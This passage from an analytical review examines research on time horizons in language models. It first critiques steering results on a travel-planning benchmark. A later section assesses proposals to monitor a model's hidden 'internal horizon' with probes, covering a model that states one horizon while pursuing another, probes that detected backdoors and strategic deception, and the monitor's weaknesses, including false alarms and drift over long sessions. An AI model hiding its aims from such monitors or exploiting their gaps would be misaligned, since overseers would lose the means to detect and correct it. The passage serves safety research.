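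Suppose the share of checks passed has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across itineraries. The average over 180 itineraries would then have a standard error of 20/√180, or 1.5 points, and the difference between two independent sets of that size would have a standard error of 2.1 points, so a gain of less than about four points could easily be noise. Comparing the same requests with and without steering would give a more precise estimate, but choosing the best of several steering strengths after seeing the results would make a chance improvement more likely.

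Part of any gain might also come from the steered model completing more plans. The unsteered model failed to produce a plan for about six of the 180 requests. If the scoring counts a missing plan as failing every check, completing those six could raise the score by as much as 3.3 points without improving any of the other itineraries.

The fall at high strength fits a broader pattern. *Why Steering Works* (2026) finds that stronger steering increases a model's preference for a concept but reduces its ability to produce coherent and valid text. Like the TravelPlanner researchers, it attributes this loss mainly to steering pushing hidden states outside their usual range.

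An itinerary also has little to do with the distant future, since it covers a few days and is good if its parts fit together. If long-term steering helps, it may do so by making the model more systematic, without lengthening the horizon over which it judges outcomes. The researchers don't know which checks improved. A gain in checks that connect one day with another, such as returning to the right city, would fit the planning explanation better than a gain in checks on individual meals.

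### Monitoring a model's internal horizon

Some researchers hope to use internal representations of time as a safety check. *What is temporal awareness?* distinguishes the horizon a model states in its answer from the internal horizon its hidden states imply. A model might recommend something harmless and short-term while its hidden states indicate a long-term plan. The project treats this gap as a warning sign and proposes a probe that needs little compute to look for it while the model runs.

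Rios-Sialer and colleagues make a related proposal for high-stakes uses. Developers would find the components that matter for a task, map how those components represent time, and intervene if the model's hidden states drift from that map. The Qwen3-32B study adds that outputs alone may not reveal that a model is pursuing a different horizon from the one it presents to users. It also warns that an attacker could use steering to push a model towards decisions its users would not want. Justin Shenk is an author of both papers, so they are not independent endorsements.

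The project supports its case with studies in which linear probes detected hidden backdoors and strategic deception, with scores of up to 0.999. To score those probes, researchers needed examples they knew to be deceptive. Horizons have no comparable test, with a model known to pursue one horizon while stating another. Researchers could create one by training a model to favour outcomes ten years away but describe its aim as quick results. They would then have to check whether a probe built on other models or tasks detected the mismatch.

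A monitor would also have to measure the internal horizon in the same units as the stated one. The probes for short-term and long-term answers give a category or a score, not a number of years, so they could not show whether a model that states a two-year horizon is working towards a five-year one. The project defines the internal horizon as the point beyond which the model gives the future no weight, but this is hard to locate in a model whose discount rate changes with how the question is asked. The hyperbolic formula has no such point, because the value of a delayed reward keeps shrinking without reaching zero.

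A model's hidden states can represent a horizon that the model has not adopted as its own. A model that summarises a report on sea levels in 2100 has to process a distant date, and one that advises a family on a pension has to represent the family's horizon. A probe might detect a long horizon in both cases, although neither model has a long-term aim. A model's answer might also differ from the horizon it represents because of a mistake. In the investment test, for example, the order of the options explains Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's errors better than a hidden plan does.

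Even a fairly accurate monitor could produce mostly false alarms if real mismatches are rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains a mismatch, and the monitor detects 99% of these but also flags 1% of ordinary conversations. In 100,000 conversations, it would raise 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Developers would need a reliable way to investigate each alarm, and the model's own explanation might not be reliable.

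As with the project's probe for code, a simple predictor that reads only the text might do as well as the monitor. The comparison should include a text classifier that sees both the prompt and the answer, because a mismatch between a long-term task and a short-term reply may be detectable from the text alone.

The proposal matters most for agents that work through many steps, but Rios-Sialer and colleagues ran all their experiments on single exchanges and warn that representations may shift over a longer conversation. A probe that works on the first message could become less accurate by the fiftieth, and a change in its reading might reflect lost accuracy rather than a change in the model's aims. Developers would have to test the probe throughout long sessions, using tasks whose real horizon they control, before relying on it to stop an agent.
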